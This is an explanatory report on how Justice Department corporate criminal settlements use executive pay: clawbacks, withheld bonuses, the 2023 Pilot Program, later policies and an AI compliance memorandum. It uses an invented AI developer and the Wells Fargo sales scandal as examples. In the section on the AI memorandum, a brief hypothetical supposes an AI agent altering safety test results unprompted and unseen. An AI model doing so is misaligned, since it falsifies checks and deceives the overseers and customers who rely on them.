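# Executive pay in Justice Department corporate resolutions: clawbacks, compliance-linked bonuses and their use at AI developers

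## Corporate criminal settlements and why prosecutors look at pay

In the United States, a company can be guilty of a federal crime and can settle the case without a trial. The settlement usually combines a fine with promises about how the company will behave. In 2023 the Justice Department's Criminal Division, whose cases include foreign bribery, fraud and money laundering, began using these settlements to change how companies pay their employees. It required companies to include legal compliance criteria in their bonus systems, and it offered smaller fines to those that withheld or recovered pay from the employees responsible.

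No AI developer has received such a reduction, as far as public records show, so the examples below use an invented one, Company A. Its head of product has a target bonus of $500,000 a year and holds $16 million of company shares.

### How a company becomes guilty

A company acts only through people, so the law needs a rule for when one person's crime counts as the company's. The federal rule is respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". According to the *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, the section on companies in the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, the employee must have acted within the scope of their duties and intended, at least in part, to benefit the company.

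The second condition is easy to meet. In a 1985 case, *United States v. Automated Medical Laboratories*, the company argued that a subsidiary's employee had broken the law out of personal ambition. The appeals court upheld the conviction because the employee's promotion depended on the company doing well and staying out of trouble with its regulator. A company can be convicted even if it made no money from the crime and made honest efforts to enforce a rule against the conduct.

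Suppose the head of product at the invented Company A hides failed safety tests from a government customer to keep a launch on schedule, mainly to raise the value of those $16 million of shares. Under the reasoning of the 1985 case, Company A would probably still be liable. An employee paid in shares gains when the company gains, so it is hard to argue that the crime served only the employee.

Because liability is this broad, much depends on prosecutors' decisions. The department's principles list eleven factors for them to weigh. One is the quality of the company's compliance program, its system for preventing and detecting violations. Another is remediation, which is what the company does after misconduct to punish those responsible and prevent a repeat. The examples of remediation include "financial compensation measures that punish wrongdoing". Pay can therefore affect whether prosecutors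 charge a company, before anyone calculates a fine.

### The forms of settlement

A corporate resolution is an agreement that ends a criminal case against a company. It takes one of three forms:

- **Guilty plea.** The company admits the crime and a court convicts and sentences it. A conviction can also cost a company its eligibility for government contracts.
- **Deferred prosecution agreement (DPA).** Prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company keeps its promises for a set term.
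- **Non-prosecution agreement (NPA).** Prosecutors file no charges so long as the company keeps its promises.

Prosecutors can decline to bring a case, sometimes on condition that the company hands over its profits from the misconduct. The U.S. Department of Justice principles describe deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) and non-prosecution agreements (NPAs) as a middle course between declining a case and seeking a conviction. A conviction may seriously harm employees, pensioners and investors who had no part in the crime, while declining the case may let a guilty company escape consequences.

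Guilty pleas are by far the most common form of settlement. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026), a law firm's annual tally that includes public declinations, counted 74 outcomes in 2025, down from 104 in 2024. Only eight were deferred prosecution agreements (DPAs) and six were non-prosecution agreements (NPAs). Since 2022, every settlement with criminal penalties and forfeiture of $1 billion or more has involved a plea.

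### How a fine is built

The calculation starts with the federal Sentencing Guidelines, which produce a range of fines. The first step under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) is to set a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table that rises with the seriousness of the offense, the company's gain from the crime, or the loss the company caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The table in the 2025 edition stops at $150 million. The Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026) raised the table's amounts for inflation, and its *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) set November 1, 2026 as the effective date.

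The company then receives a culpability score, which starts at 5 points. It gains up to 5 more if senior people took part in the crime, condoned it or willfully ignored it, with larger companies gaining more. Obstructing the investigation adds 3. An effective compliance program takes off 3, though a company usually loses that reduction when senior people were involved. Cooperating and accepting responsibility takes off 2, or 5 if the company also reported the crime promptly. The final score determines the multipliers for the bottom and top of the fine range. At a score of 10 or more, they are 2 and 4, so the range runs from two to four times the base fine.

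The Justice Department then applies a percentage discount for cooperation and remediation. According to the department's *Corporate Enforcement Note*, a report from midway through the pay program's term, the chemical company Albemarle received 45% off the low end of its fine range, and the software company SAP received 40% off its fine. Any credit for pay withheld or recovered comes on top of that discount. The pay credit does not reduce restitution to victims or the surrender of criminal profits, which are separate payments.

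The table below follows these steps for the invented Company A, assuming 600 employees and a $50 million gain from the crime.

| Step | Invented Company A |
|---|---|
| Base fine, equal to the gain | $50 million |
| Culpability score: 5, plus 3 for a senior manager's part in the crime, minus 2 for cooperating and accepting responsibility | 6 |
| Multipliers at a score of 6 | 1.2 and 2.4 |
| Guidelines range | $60 million to $120 million |
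| Fine after a 40% discount from the low end | $36 million |
| Fine after credit for the head of product's unpaid $500,000 bonus | $35.5 million |

Cooperation counts in both the score and the discount. The credit for the bonus reduces the fine by little more than 1%. One more percentage point of discount would save this hypothetical company $600,000, which is more than that credit. Disciplining the employee may therefore save the company more as evidence of remediation than through the credit. The U.S. Department of Justice described SAP's refusal to pay culpable employees as an important part of the remediation behind its 40% discount.

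### The vocabulary of pay

A company's control over an employee's pay depends largely on whether the employee already has it. A bonus is paid on top of salary and usually depends on results over a year. The target bonus is the amount due if those results meet the plan. An equity grant is a promise of shares, or of the right to buy them. Employees normally earn the shares in stages over several years, and the shares vest when the right to them becomes unconditional.

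The head of product at the invented Company A has $8 million of vested shares, none of them sold, and $8 million still unvested. If the company discovers the hidden test results in November, it has three options:

- **Withholding:** it refuses to pay this year's $500,000 bonus.
- **Forfeiture:** it cancels the $8 million of shares that have not vested. (Criminal lawyers also use this word for the surrender of property to the government, which is a different thing.)
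- **Clawback:** it demands the return of last year's bonus, or of the shares that have vested.

The first two involve money the company still holds, while a clawback requires recovering money from someone who may refuse to return it or may have spent it.

### The case for making pay carry part of the cost

A company pays a criminal fine out of its own funds, so the loss falls on its shareholders. The employees who committed the crime may have earned bonuses on the business it brought in, and they keep those bonuses unless the company acts. Lisa Monaco, then Deputy Attorney General, the Justice Department's second-ranking official, addressed this problem in her memorandum of September 15, 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Further Revisions to Corporate Criminal Enforcement Policies* (2022). She called for ways to shift the burden of penalties from shareholders, who "in many cases do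 not have a role in misconduct", to the people more directly responsible.

The memorandum also relied on deterrence, since employees who stand to lose pay have a reason to avoid legal "gray areas". But companies often discover misconduct long after they have paid the people involved, so a penalty that affects only future pay may come too late. The U.S. Department of Justice therefore told prosecutors to check whether pay systems allow discipline after the fact, through clawbacks or by holding part of the pay in escrow, and whether companies had used those powers.

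The burden-shifting argument is weaker when shareholders are not just bystanders, which is not always the case. Under the Justice Department's own principles, punishing shareholders is less troubling where they "have substantially profited, even unknowingly", from widespread crime. At a company whose staff own much of the stock, some shareholders may also have committed the offense, like the head of product in the hypothetical example.

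The fine credit also moves money away from the government. If the hypothetical Company A withholds the $500,000 bonus, it keeps that sum and pays $500,000 less in fines. Its shareholders end up $1 million better off than if it had paid the bonus and the full fine. Half of that gain comes from the employee, and the other half is fine money that would mostly have gone to a federal fund for crime victims. In effect, the government pays the company to discipline its employee, which may be a fair price for deterrence.

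A company eager to satisfy prosecutors could take pay from the wrong person. Dechert's *DOJ Criminal Division Announces Pilot Program Targeting Corporate Compensation Arrangements* (2023), a law firm's briefing for companies, points out that a company's admission of guilt does not establish the guilt of any particular employee. Juries have acquitted employees whose companies had already admitted responsibility for their actions.

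### From the 2022 memorandum to the Pilot Program

Monaco's memorandum gave the whole department its first common guidance on judging companies' pay plans. Monaco also asked the Criminal Division to work out, by the end of 2022, how to reward companies that use clawbacks. The division set up a working group, which heard from company lawyers, compliance experts and federal regulators. The department later summarized what the group learned as four findings.

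The group concluded that companies need to reward good conduct as well as penalize bad conduct. It also heard that recovering pay is hard, because a lawsuit can cost more than it brings in and some countries' employment laws protect the pay even of people convicted over the misconduct. Experts told the group that withholding money not yet paid is simpler, and early results support them. The first three companies to earn the fine credit, Albemarle, SAP and TD Bank, all withheld pay and clawed none back.

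The group also heard that prosecutors should leave room for different designs because companies and industries differ. Many experts thought that money was only one part of building a culture in which people follow the law.

Justice Department resolutions were already addressing executive pay in December 2022. That month, Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, agreed as part of a guilty plea to add compliance to its performance reviews, so that an executive with a failing compliance score would get no bonus. The department's Criminal Division also declined to prosecute the company Safran and cited Safran's withholding of deferred pay from a former employee involved in the misconduct.

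Monaco announced the new program on March 2, 2023. In *Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco Delivers Remarks at American Bar Association*, she argued that nothing demands personal investment "like having skin in the game". The next day Kenneth Polite, then head of the Criminal Division, gave the details. In *Assistant Attorney General Kenneth A. Polite, Jr. Delivers Keynote*, he cautioned that companies should weigh the cost of a clawback lawsuit and its chance of success before starting one, because the department was "not trying to incentivize waste".

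The department published the terms that day as *The Criminal Division’s Pilot Program Regarding Compensation Incentives and Clawbacks* (2023). The Pilot Program took effect on March 15, 2023 for a planned three years, and it had two parts:

1. Every company that entered a corporate resolution with the Criminal Division had to build compliance criteria into its pay and bonus system.
2. A company that cooperated fully and remediated could earn a reduction in its fine for pay it withheld or recovered from culpable employees, and from supervisors who knew of the misconduct or were willfully blind to it.

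Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact that one believes is probably true. Including it matters at the hypothetical Company A, where the chief executive might suspect that the head of product hid the test results and take care not to ask.

The program covered only the Criminal Division's cases, which are a small part of federal corporate enforcement. By Gibson Dunn's count, the division's Fraud Section took part in 33 of the 261 corporate outcomes from 2023 through 2025. Local U.S. Attorney's Offices took part in 85% of the 2025 outcomes.

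## Which policy applies to a case today

The Pilot Program's planned three-year term ended in March 2026. No public notice has surfaced that the Justice Department extended the program, replaced it or let it lapse, and the department's website still describes it in the present tense. A company that settles a case in December 2026 therefore cannot count on a smaller fine in return for withholding pay.

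Pay can still affect the outcome because prosecutors also judge companies under several other documents, some of which apply far more widely than the Pilot Program did. The table lists these documents roughly in order of authority.

| Document | Issuer | Cases it covers | Bearing on pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles of Federal Prosecution of Business Organizations | Justice Department, in its manual for prosecutors | Corporate criminal cases across the department | Financial penalties for wrongdoers count as remediation |
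| AI compliance memorandum (December 3, 2026) | Attorney General | Companies that develop, deploy or use AI | Supplements the principles and the ECCP |
| Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy, or CEP (March 10, 2026) | Deputy Attorney General | Corporate criminal cases across the department, except antitrust | Employee discipline is part of the remediation that earns leniency |
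| Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs, or ECCP (last update September 2024) | Criminal Division | Reviews of compliance programs | Includes questions about bonuses and clawbacks |
| Pilot Program (March 2023) | Criminal Division | Criminal Division cases only | Compliance criteria in bonuses, and the fine credit |

All five are instructions to prosecutors rather than laws. Todd Blanche, then Deputy Attorney General, previewed the department-wide CEP in a December 2025 speech and repeated the usual caveat that such policies are internal guidance, according to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *DOJ Deputy Attorney General's Keynote Address at ACI Conference* (2025). The Pilot Program had a similar caveat in a footnote. If the invented Company A had relied on the program and withheld a bonus from its head of product, and prosecutors had then refused the credit, the company could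 not have sued for it.

### Whether the Pilot Program has expired

The Criminal Division was to decide at the end of the program's three years whether to extend or change it. The Justice Department included no automatic renewal, so the simplest reading is that the program ended then, unless the division decided otherwise without announcing it.

The department's website partly supports the opposite view. Two of its pages, *Corporate Enforcement* and *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement*, list the Pilot Program alongside the department-wide CEP, so someone updated both pages on or after March 10, 2026 and kept the program listed. The first page describes the program as one that "requires" every company resolving a case with the Criminal Division to adopt compliance criteria.

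This is weak evidence because the same page still lists the Criminal Division's older version of the CEP, which the department-wide policy replaced, and a temporary amendment to that older version from August 2024. It also calls the Pilot Program a "three-year initiative" announced in March 2023, and those three years have passed. Most likely the staff who added the new policy did not revise the older text around it. Lawyers for a company like the hypothetical Company A would need to ask prosecutors before the company relied on the credit.

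### Whether the department-wide policy replaced it

The CEP began in 2016 as a policy of the unit that prosecutes bribery of foreign officials. The Criminal Division extended it to all its cases in 2018 and revised it in May 2025. The March 10, 2026 version applies across the department. It replaces any corporate enforcement policy "currently in effect" that belongs to a single component (a division or other unit of the department) or U.S. Attorney's Office, according to a clause quoted in Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026).

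The Pilot Program was "currently in effect" on March 10, five days before it was due to expire. It was specific to one component and told prosecutors how to set corporate fines. Read literally, the new policy ended it.

There are two reasons to doubt that reading. First, the U.S. Department of Justice wrote the program to supplement the CEP, not to modify it, and the credit came "in addition to any other reduction available under applicable policy". Prosecutors could therefore apply both without contradiction. Second, the Attorney General's AI compliance memorandum, issued nine months later, supplements the ECCP, another Criminal Division document, so the clause evidently did not supersede everything the division had written about corporate cases. However, the ECCP is only a list of questions, while the Pilot Program changed what companies paid, which makes it more like the CEP.

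The argument that the program survived is therefore reasonable, but it covers only March 10 to March 15. After that, the program would still have needed an extension and some revision, because it took its definitions of cooperation and remediation from the version of the CEP that the new policy replaced.

### How pay counts under the 2026 policy

Under the CEP, a company that reports its own misconduct and meets the policy's conditions can avoid charges. A company that reports but misses one of those conditions, which lawyers call a "near miss", can receive a non-prosecution agreement (NPA) and a fine 50% to 75% below the low end of its range. For all other companies, prosecutors choose the form of the settlement and can reduce the fine by at most 50%, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. The May 2025 version gave near misses a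 flat 75% reduction.

The change gives prosecutors more discretion over near misses. Suppose the invented Company A had reported the hidden safety tests, but too late to avoid charges, and the low end of its fine range was still $60 million. Its fine would have been $15 million under the 2025 policy, but could be anywhere from $15 million to $30 million under the 2026 policy. That $15 million difference is thirty times the head of product's $500,000 bonus, so the company would have good reason to give prosecutors strong evidence of remediation, such as by withholding that bonus.

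An appendix to the policy defines "timely and appropriate remediation", as A&O Shearman's *US DOJ releases new uniform corporate enforcement policy* explains. Mondaq's *Department of Justice Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Criminal Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure* lists discipline among the policy's expectations, along with analysis of the misconduct's root causes. Taking away a culpable employee's bonus is a form of discipline. The department's principles, which rank above the CEP and have no end date, go further by naming financial penalties for wrongdoers as an example of remediation. A company can therefore ask for credit for withholding pay without mentioning the Pilot Program.

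The credit a company could ask for today is less certain than what the Pilot Program offered. The program gave a dollar of credit for each dollar withheld, on top of the percentage discount. Under the CEP, remediation counts toward the discount itself, which has an upper limit and no formula tying it to the sum withheld. If the hypothetical Company A had not reported itself and had already earned the full 50% discount, its fine would be $30 million. Withholding the bonus would have reduced that fine to $29.5 million under the program, but would not change it under the CEP alone.

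The credit has no value to a company that avoids charges, because there is no fine to reduce. The program also did not require compliance criteria in those cases, since it applied only to corporate resolutions. Pay discipline can still help a company avoid charges, as Safran's withholding of deferred pay did in 2022.

In the May 2025 version of its policy, the Department of Justice encouraged companies to report potential wrongdoing as early as possible, even before finishing an internal investigation. A company that reports this early may have to decide on bonuses before it knows who was responsible. Albemarle dealt with this problem by freezing future bonuses for people it suspected, so it still held the money when the case ended.

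### Pay terms in old and new agreements

A signed agreement binds the company for its full term, even if the policy behind it changes or is withdrawn. By November 2024, sixteen companies, including the crypto exchange Binance and the defense contractor Raytheon, had promised the Criminal Division that they would build compliance criteria into their pay systems, according to the Department of Justice's midterm report on the program, *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement Note*. The program required each company to report to the division every year on how it was carrying out the promise.

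TD Bank also predicted that it would withhold more pay after its settlement, and prosecutors let it defer part of its fine while it tried to do so. If it succeeds, it earns a further reduction in the fine. Otherwise it owes the deferred amount at the end of the term, less any credit prosecutors allow for a good-faith attempt. The expiry of the Pilot Program would not cancel this arrangement.

The two halves of the program may be treated differently in new agreements. The requirement to adopt compliance criteria could continue with little change, because prosecutors were already imposing it on some companies before the program existed, as in Danske Bank's plea in December 2022. In March 2023 the division also revised Attachment C, the list of minimum compliance requirements that it adds to its corporate resolutions, and prosecutors can keep using that list after the program's term.

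The fine credit is more likely to lapse, because the dollar-for-dollar reduction came from the program. To keep granting it, prosecutors would need an extension of the program or would have to use their general discretion in the same way.

Because of this difference, some terms in recent agreements are better evidence than others of whether the program survived. An agreement from late 2025 cannot show whether it did, because the program was still running then. In a Criminal Division agreement signed after March 15, 2026, a promise to add compliance criteria would be weak evidence, since prosecutors were asking for such promises before 2023. A dollar-for-dollar reduction in the same agreement would be much better evidence. The latest tally of either term on the department's enforcement page is from November 2024.

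### The new Fraud Division

Even if the Criminal Division did extend the program, the division now has fewer prosecutors to apply it. In January 2026 the White House announced a new National Fraud Enforcement Division, and in March the Senate confirmed Colin McDonald to lead it. In April Blanche, by then acting Attorney General, ordered more than 150 prosecutors to move there from the Criminal Division. *What DOJ Fraud Division Rule Resolves And What It Doesn't* (Day, Feagles and Vrestona, 2026) reports that the rule establishing the new division took effect on August 24 and describes the new division as the department's first significant new component since 2006.

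The Pilot Program covered "all corporate matters handled by the Division", meaning the Criminal Division. That wording does not cover a case that the Fraud Division handles alone, but the CEP does. A policy memo directs the new division's prosecutors to follow the Justice Department's corporate enforcement policies, according to MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*.

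The hypothetical Company A could easily end up in a Fraud Division case, since its head of product deceived a government customer. In a memo released on October 1, 2026, the department told prosecutors they "must place great weight" on a new list of factors when considering charges in corporate fraud cases. Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities* reports that the factors include whether a case involves government programs or threats to national security. Either could apply to a case against an AI developer that sells to federal agencies. In a Fraud Division case, Company A would have to argue that its $500,000 counts as remediation under the CEP.

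Appel (2026) reports in *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* that the new division's Corporate Enforcement Section will also oversee businesses' compliance with criminal resolutions. That work may matter more now that the department is using fewer monitors, the outside experts who check on a company during its settlement. Debevoise notes that under the 2026 CEP, the department will not impose a monitor on a company that reports itself and cooperates fully. If such a company promises to change its bonus system, prosecutors have to judge the change largely from the company's own reports.

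The division also plans a whistleblower program to encourage tips about business fraud. If employees have a reason to go to the government themselves, a company that hopes to report first has less time. At the hypothetical Company A, any engineer who saw the failed tests could report them.

### The AI compliance memorandum

On December 3, 2026, Blanche, now Attorney General, sent the heads of all the department's components and every U.S. attorney guidance on how prosecutors should judge compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. The memorandum uses the term "Super Intelligence" because an executive order that President Trump signed in September directs federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". Despite the name, the memorandum's definition is based on an existing statute and is broad enough to include many ordinary business tools as well as the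 most advanced models, as Robinson (2026) points out in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*.

The guidance creates no new legal obligations and requires no particular technology or method of testing or record-keeping. It supplements the compliance section of the department's principles and the ECCP. The Criminal Division added questions about AI risk to the ECCP in September 2024. The department's Super Intelligence Task Force helped prepare the memorandum and may revise it.

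Blanche organized the guidance around six principles. The first concerns liability: "Using SI does not change the elements of an offense". Unexpected behavior by an AI system is not by itself a crime, but a company cannot escape criminal law by giving a task to an AI system. Liability depends on whether the responsible people took part with the state of mind that the offense requires. For some offenses, willful blindness is enough.

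Pay measures also depend on what people knew and did. Suppose an AI agent at the invented Company A altered the safety results without being asked and without anyone at the company knowing. On those facts alone, there would be no crime and no culpable employee. The company could still cut a manager's bonus for careless supervision, but the cut would not fit the Pilot Program's terms, which did not cover mere carelessness. If the head of product learned of the alteration and sent the results to the customer anyway, ordinary fraud law could apply to that decision.

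A footnote to the first principle cites the False Claims Act, a civil law against cheating the government out of money. The hypothetical company could therefore also face a civil claim from its government customer. The fine credit would not reduce that claim, because the credit applied only to criminal fines.

The second principle separates weak controls from crime. Prosecutors may find a company's controls deficient without having shown that anyone intended to break the law, although Blanche noted exceptions such as the Bank Secrecy Act, the anti-money-laundering law behind TD Bank's case. Misconduct also does not prove that a compliance program was ineffective. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a passage saying that early detection "can strongly support a finding that the program was working effectively" if it leads to timely remediation and self-reporting.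 That gives an AI developer a reason to reward employees who find and report problems, even when a report delays a launch.

Under the third principle, prosecutors ask the basic questions they ask of any compliance program: whether it is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. Under the fourth, which deals with delegation, they look at what the company allowed an AI system to do, who was responsible for overseeing it, and whether the controls were reasonable for the risk. Telling a system to "follow the law" is not enough to show that the controls work.

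The fifth principle, on records, may be the most useful for decisions about pay. Prosecutors are to ask whether a company's records reliably show the instructions, decisions and warnings around its use of AI, and what the system did. The memorandum gives the example of zero data retention, in which an AI provider does not store a customer's prompts or the system's answers. Prosecutors should ask whether this was a reasonable choice given the risks, though Blanche did not forbid it.

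A company needs the same records to take pay from the right person. To withhold the head of product's bonus, the invented Company A would have to show that the head of product received the failed results before the customer received the false ones. To seek the chief executive's pay as well, it would need evidence of what the chief executive knew or avoided learning. Without logs and messages from the time, the company might punish the wrong employee or be unable to defend its decision in court.

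Blanche also disclaimed any role for the department as a "general regulator" of AI development or deployment. His public remarks emphasized enforcement, and the Department of Justice (2026) announcement quoted him promising to "continue investigating and prosecuting SI misconduct". The two positions are compatible because prosecutors still need an existing offense. An AI developer does not commit a crime merely by releasing a product early after thin testing, but lying to a customer about the tests may be a crime.

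Neither the department's announcement nor Smalley's report mentions bonuses, equity or clawbacks, though the nine-page memorandum itself might. Prosecutors would consider pay either way, because the memorandum supplements the ECCP, which has included detailed questions about pay since March 2023.

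## What prosecutors ask about pay

Prosecutors examine a company's pay mainly through the questions in the ECCP. The Criminal Division first published the ECCP in 2017 (Good, Dunn and Wykowska, 2024, *Key Updates to the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*). The pay questions do not depend on the Pilot Program and have no end date. Prosecutors were still using the September 2024 version in 2026 (Mondaq, *Despite Reduced Enforcement, Strong Compliance Programs Remain Essential*).

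The answers help prosecutors decide what form a settlement should take, how large any fine should be and what the company must promise. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) describes its questions as "neither a checklist nor a formula", so a company does not pass or fail on any single answer.

### Pay as a cause and pay as a response

Prosecutors want to know whether pay helped cause the misconduct and whether the company used pay to respond to it. A company can do badly on one point and well on the other. Suppose the head of product at the invented Company A could earn the $500,000 bonus only by launching on a fixed date. The bonus may then have helped cause the false report to the customer, but the company could still respond by withholding the payment.

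When deciding whether to charge a company, prosecutors judge the compliance program it had when the crime took place and the one it has when they make their decision. A bonus that rewarded the crime counts against the earlier program, whatever the company does later. New bonus terms can still improve the program before prosecutors decide, and disciplining the people responsible counts as remediation.

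The discount on the fine depends on what the company does after the misconduct. Under the 2026 CEP, the company must also address the root causes it finds, according to Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First Ever Department Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. If the hypothetical Company A withheld the bonus but put the same deadline in next year's plan, the next head of product would have the same reason to lie.

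This can put a company's lawyers in an awkward position, because a finding that the bonus plan encouraged the crime is also evidence that the compliance program was weak at the time. But omitting the finding would undermine the company's claim to have fixed the problem, and would probably gain little, since prosecutors can read the bonus plan themselves.

Marnee Rand of the Justice Department told a conference in March 2026 that companies should start improving compliance once they understand the root cause of a problem, rather than during settlement talks, Mondaq reports. The department's *Report on the Pilot Program Regarding Compensation Incentives and Clawbacks* says the Criminal Division was telling its prosecutors to bring up pay policies early in an investigation, so that companies could show progress before the charging decision.

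### Do incentives reward compliance?

Prosecutors ask whether compliance work helps people's careers and whether it is a significant factor in managers' bonuses. The ECCP does not list the records that would answer these questions, but obvious ones are the bonus plan, the scorecards that rate employees against their targets, and promotion files. A plan that lists integrity as a value but gives it no effect on the bonus is weak evidence that compliance affects pay, and so is a scorecard on which everyone gets full marks for compliance, including people under investigation.

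Under the ECCP, prosecutors also ask whether employees can reach commercial targets while obeying the law. Suppose safety testing at a hypothetical Company A takes ten weeks, but the bonus plan requires a launch in six. The planning documents would show the conflict, and the company would look careless if nobody had compared the two figures. Prosecutors also ask whether compliance staff had any say in the targets, which the minutes of the board committee that sets executive pay would show.

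Prosecutors also ask who sets the pay of the employees who investigate misconduct. If the head of product decided the bonuses of people investigating complaints about the product, those investigators would have a reason to be lenient.

### Can the company still reach the pay?

Prosecutors may consider whether the company defers some pay or holds it in escrow, and whether it can cancel or recover that pay if misconduct comes to light. The answer should be in the equity grant agreements, bonus terms and employment contracts. A general statement in an employee handbook is weaker, because the employee may never have agreed to it. A clause that applies only when the company corrects its published accounts would be too narrow to cover hidden safety tests.

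At the hypothetical Company A, prosecutors would look for a term allowing the company to cancel the head of product's unvested shares for misconduct. Under the ECCP, prosecutors also ask what percentage of executive pay encourages "enduring ethical business objectives". Shares that merely vest slowly probably don't count toward that percentage, because they still reward whatever raises their price.

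### Has the company taken pay back?

A recovery policy is weak evidence if the company has never used it. Prosecutors ask for specific examples, such as a denied promotion, a cancelled award or a recovered bonus. They also ask whether the company made a good-faith effort to follow its policy in response to the misconduct under investigation. Demand letters, payroll entries and board minutes could show that effort.

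When an executive leaves over a compliance violation, prosecutors ask how open the company was with employees about the terms of the separation. If the hypothetical Company A let its head of product resign quietly with a full bonus, a written policy against rewarding misconduct would not help it much.

Some companies will answer that the law prevented them from recovering pay. The ECCP allows for this by calling for recovery only where practicable and lawful. But if a company relies on foreign law, prosecutors are to ask how it concluded that the law barred recovery. Written advice from local lawyers would be a much better answer than an assumption.

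### Do penalties fall evenly across ranks?

Prosecutors ask whether the company treated similar cases differently, and why. The best evidence is a discipline log that records each person's rank, offense and penalty. The company has a problem if it dismissed engineers for conduct for which vice presidents received a warning, or if it kept no central log and cannot tell whether this happened.

The ECCP covers more managers than the fine credit did, because prosecutors also ask whether the company considered discipline for failures in supervision. If the chief executive of the hypothetical Company A was merely careless, cutting their bonus could still help show remediation.

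A company can discipline employees consistently without giving them identical penalties. Prosecutors ask whether it treats employees who took part in misconduct differently if they reported it internally. A lighter penalty for those who came forward may therefore count in the company's favor.

### How much pay has changed?

The ECCP also asks how much "compensation has in fact been impacted (either positively or negatively)" because of compliance. For executives the company has found responsible for wrongdoing, it asks what percentage of their pay the company cancelled or recovered. Payroll data and the compensation committee's records should provide both figures.

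A large sum can be a small percentage of an executive's pay. At the invented Company A, withholding the $500,000 bonus would affect only 3% of the head of product's $16.5 million in bonus and shares. Cancelling the $8 million of unvested shares as well would raise that share to 52%.

A company that has clawed back or withheld no pay may have had no misconduct to punish. Zero is a weak answer, though, if the company's discipline log lists proven violations and its payroll records show full bonuses for the people responsible.

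### Sales goals at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo is probably the clearest example of a company whose pay system encouraged crime. The bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) presents the findings of its independent directors, whose lawyers conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents.

The bank's branch business, the Community Bank, set goals for how many accounts, cards and other products its employees sold. People at the bank called the goals "50/50 plans" because leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. A company with such goals would struggle to show prosecutors that its targets were achievable.

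Thousands of employees cheated to meet the goals. They forged signatures, opened accounts without customers' consent and altered contact details so that customers would not find out. The bank admitted these practices in its settlement, according to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*.

The bank did try to measure the quality of sales. It tracked the share of new accounts that customers funded, and in 2010 it required district managers to keep that share at 85% or risk a smaller bonus. Some employees got around the measure by moving customers' money into unauthorized accounts to make them look used. Consultants later identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts that employees may have opened and funded this way. An AI developer that ties bonuses to safety test scores could have a similar problem if the people who earn the bonuses can influence the scores.

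The bonuses were small. In early 2012 a branch banker could earn $250 a quarter for about nine qualifying sales a day, or $800 for 13. The extra $550 worked out to little more than $2 for each of the roughly 240 additional sales over some 60 working days. Pressure from managers, rather than bonuses, was the reason employees most often gave for breaking the rules. Managers ranked branches against each other, and many employees feared that missing a goal would cost them their jobs. Prosecutors who read only the bonus plan would have missed much of what caused the misconduct.

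The bank's own data link the targets to bad sales. Every January it raised daily targets for a sales campaign, and from 2008 customers funded a smaller share of new accounts that month than in the average month. This is useful evidence because much else stayed the same when the targets rose. Allegations of misconduct also fell after the bank slowed the growth of its goals in 2013, but this longer trend is harder to interpret because the bank was also devoting more resources to the problem by then.

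### Warnings inside the bank

In 2002 the Community Bank created a task force on sales violations and changed some of its incentive plans. In 2004 an internal investigator reported that sales manipulation cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year. Also in 2004, Carrie Tolstedt, who later ran the Community Bank, warned in an email that it was "asking for trouble" to pay bankers for daily sales alone while also offering products that encouraged bad selling.

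The bank kept the goals and treated the violations as the fault of individuals, firing about 5,300 employees for them between January 2011 and March 2016. When John Stumpf, the chief executive, learned in 2013 that the bank had fired 1% of employees over sales violations, he and other leaders took the figure as proof that nearly everyone else was behaving properly. But it included only the people the bank had caught. A long record of discipline can therefore be a weak answer to prosecutors if the company never asked why so many people broke the same rule.

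The directors had some interest in blaming management, and Tolstedt declined to be interviewed. But the directors also criticized their own board for acting slowly, and the bank later admitted to prosecutors that top Community Bank managers knew of the misconduct as early as 2002 and knew the goals were making it worse.

### The 2020 resolution and the executives' pay

On February 21, 2020, Wells Fargo agreed to pay $3 billion, including $500 million for harmed investors, to settle criminal and civil claims. It entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement and admitted to creating false bank records and to identity theft, according to Paul Weiss' *Wells Fargo Reaches Resolutions with DOJ and SEC for $3 Billion*.

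The board had already acted on executives' pay in 2016 and 2017. Wells Fargo put the total at more than $180 million, most of it from these measures:

| Executive | Measure | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Carrie Tolstedt, head of the Community Bank | Cancelled unvested equity | $19 million |
| Carrie Tolstedt | Cancelled outstanding stock options | $47 million |
| John Stumpf, chief executive | Cancelled unvested equity | $41 million |
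| John Stumpf | Clawback of incentive pay received in March 2016 | $28 million |
| Eight other senior executives | No 2016 bonus, and smaller payouts from 2014 share awards | $32 million |

The bank's announcement described both Tolstedt's $47 million and Stumpf's $28 million as clawbacks, but only Stumpf had received the money. The bank still controlled about 85% of the total.

The amounts would answer the ECCP's questions well, but the timing would not. The first of these measures came on September 25, 2016, seventeen days after the bank settled with regulators over the accounts. By then it had been firing lower-level employees over sales violations for more than a decade.

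The board did better at matching penalties to responsibility. It fired two regional leaders who had pushed sales especially hard, and it treated senior leaders differently if they had challenged the goals in good faith. The eight other executives, including the heads of risk, law, human resources and audit, lost pay because the board held senior leadership collectively accountable. The bank also addressed the cause by abolishing product sales goals and, in January 2017, introducing bonuses based on customer service.

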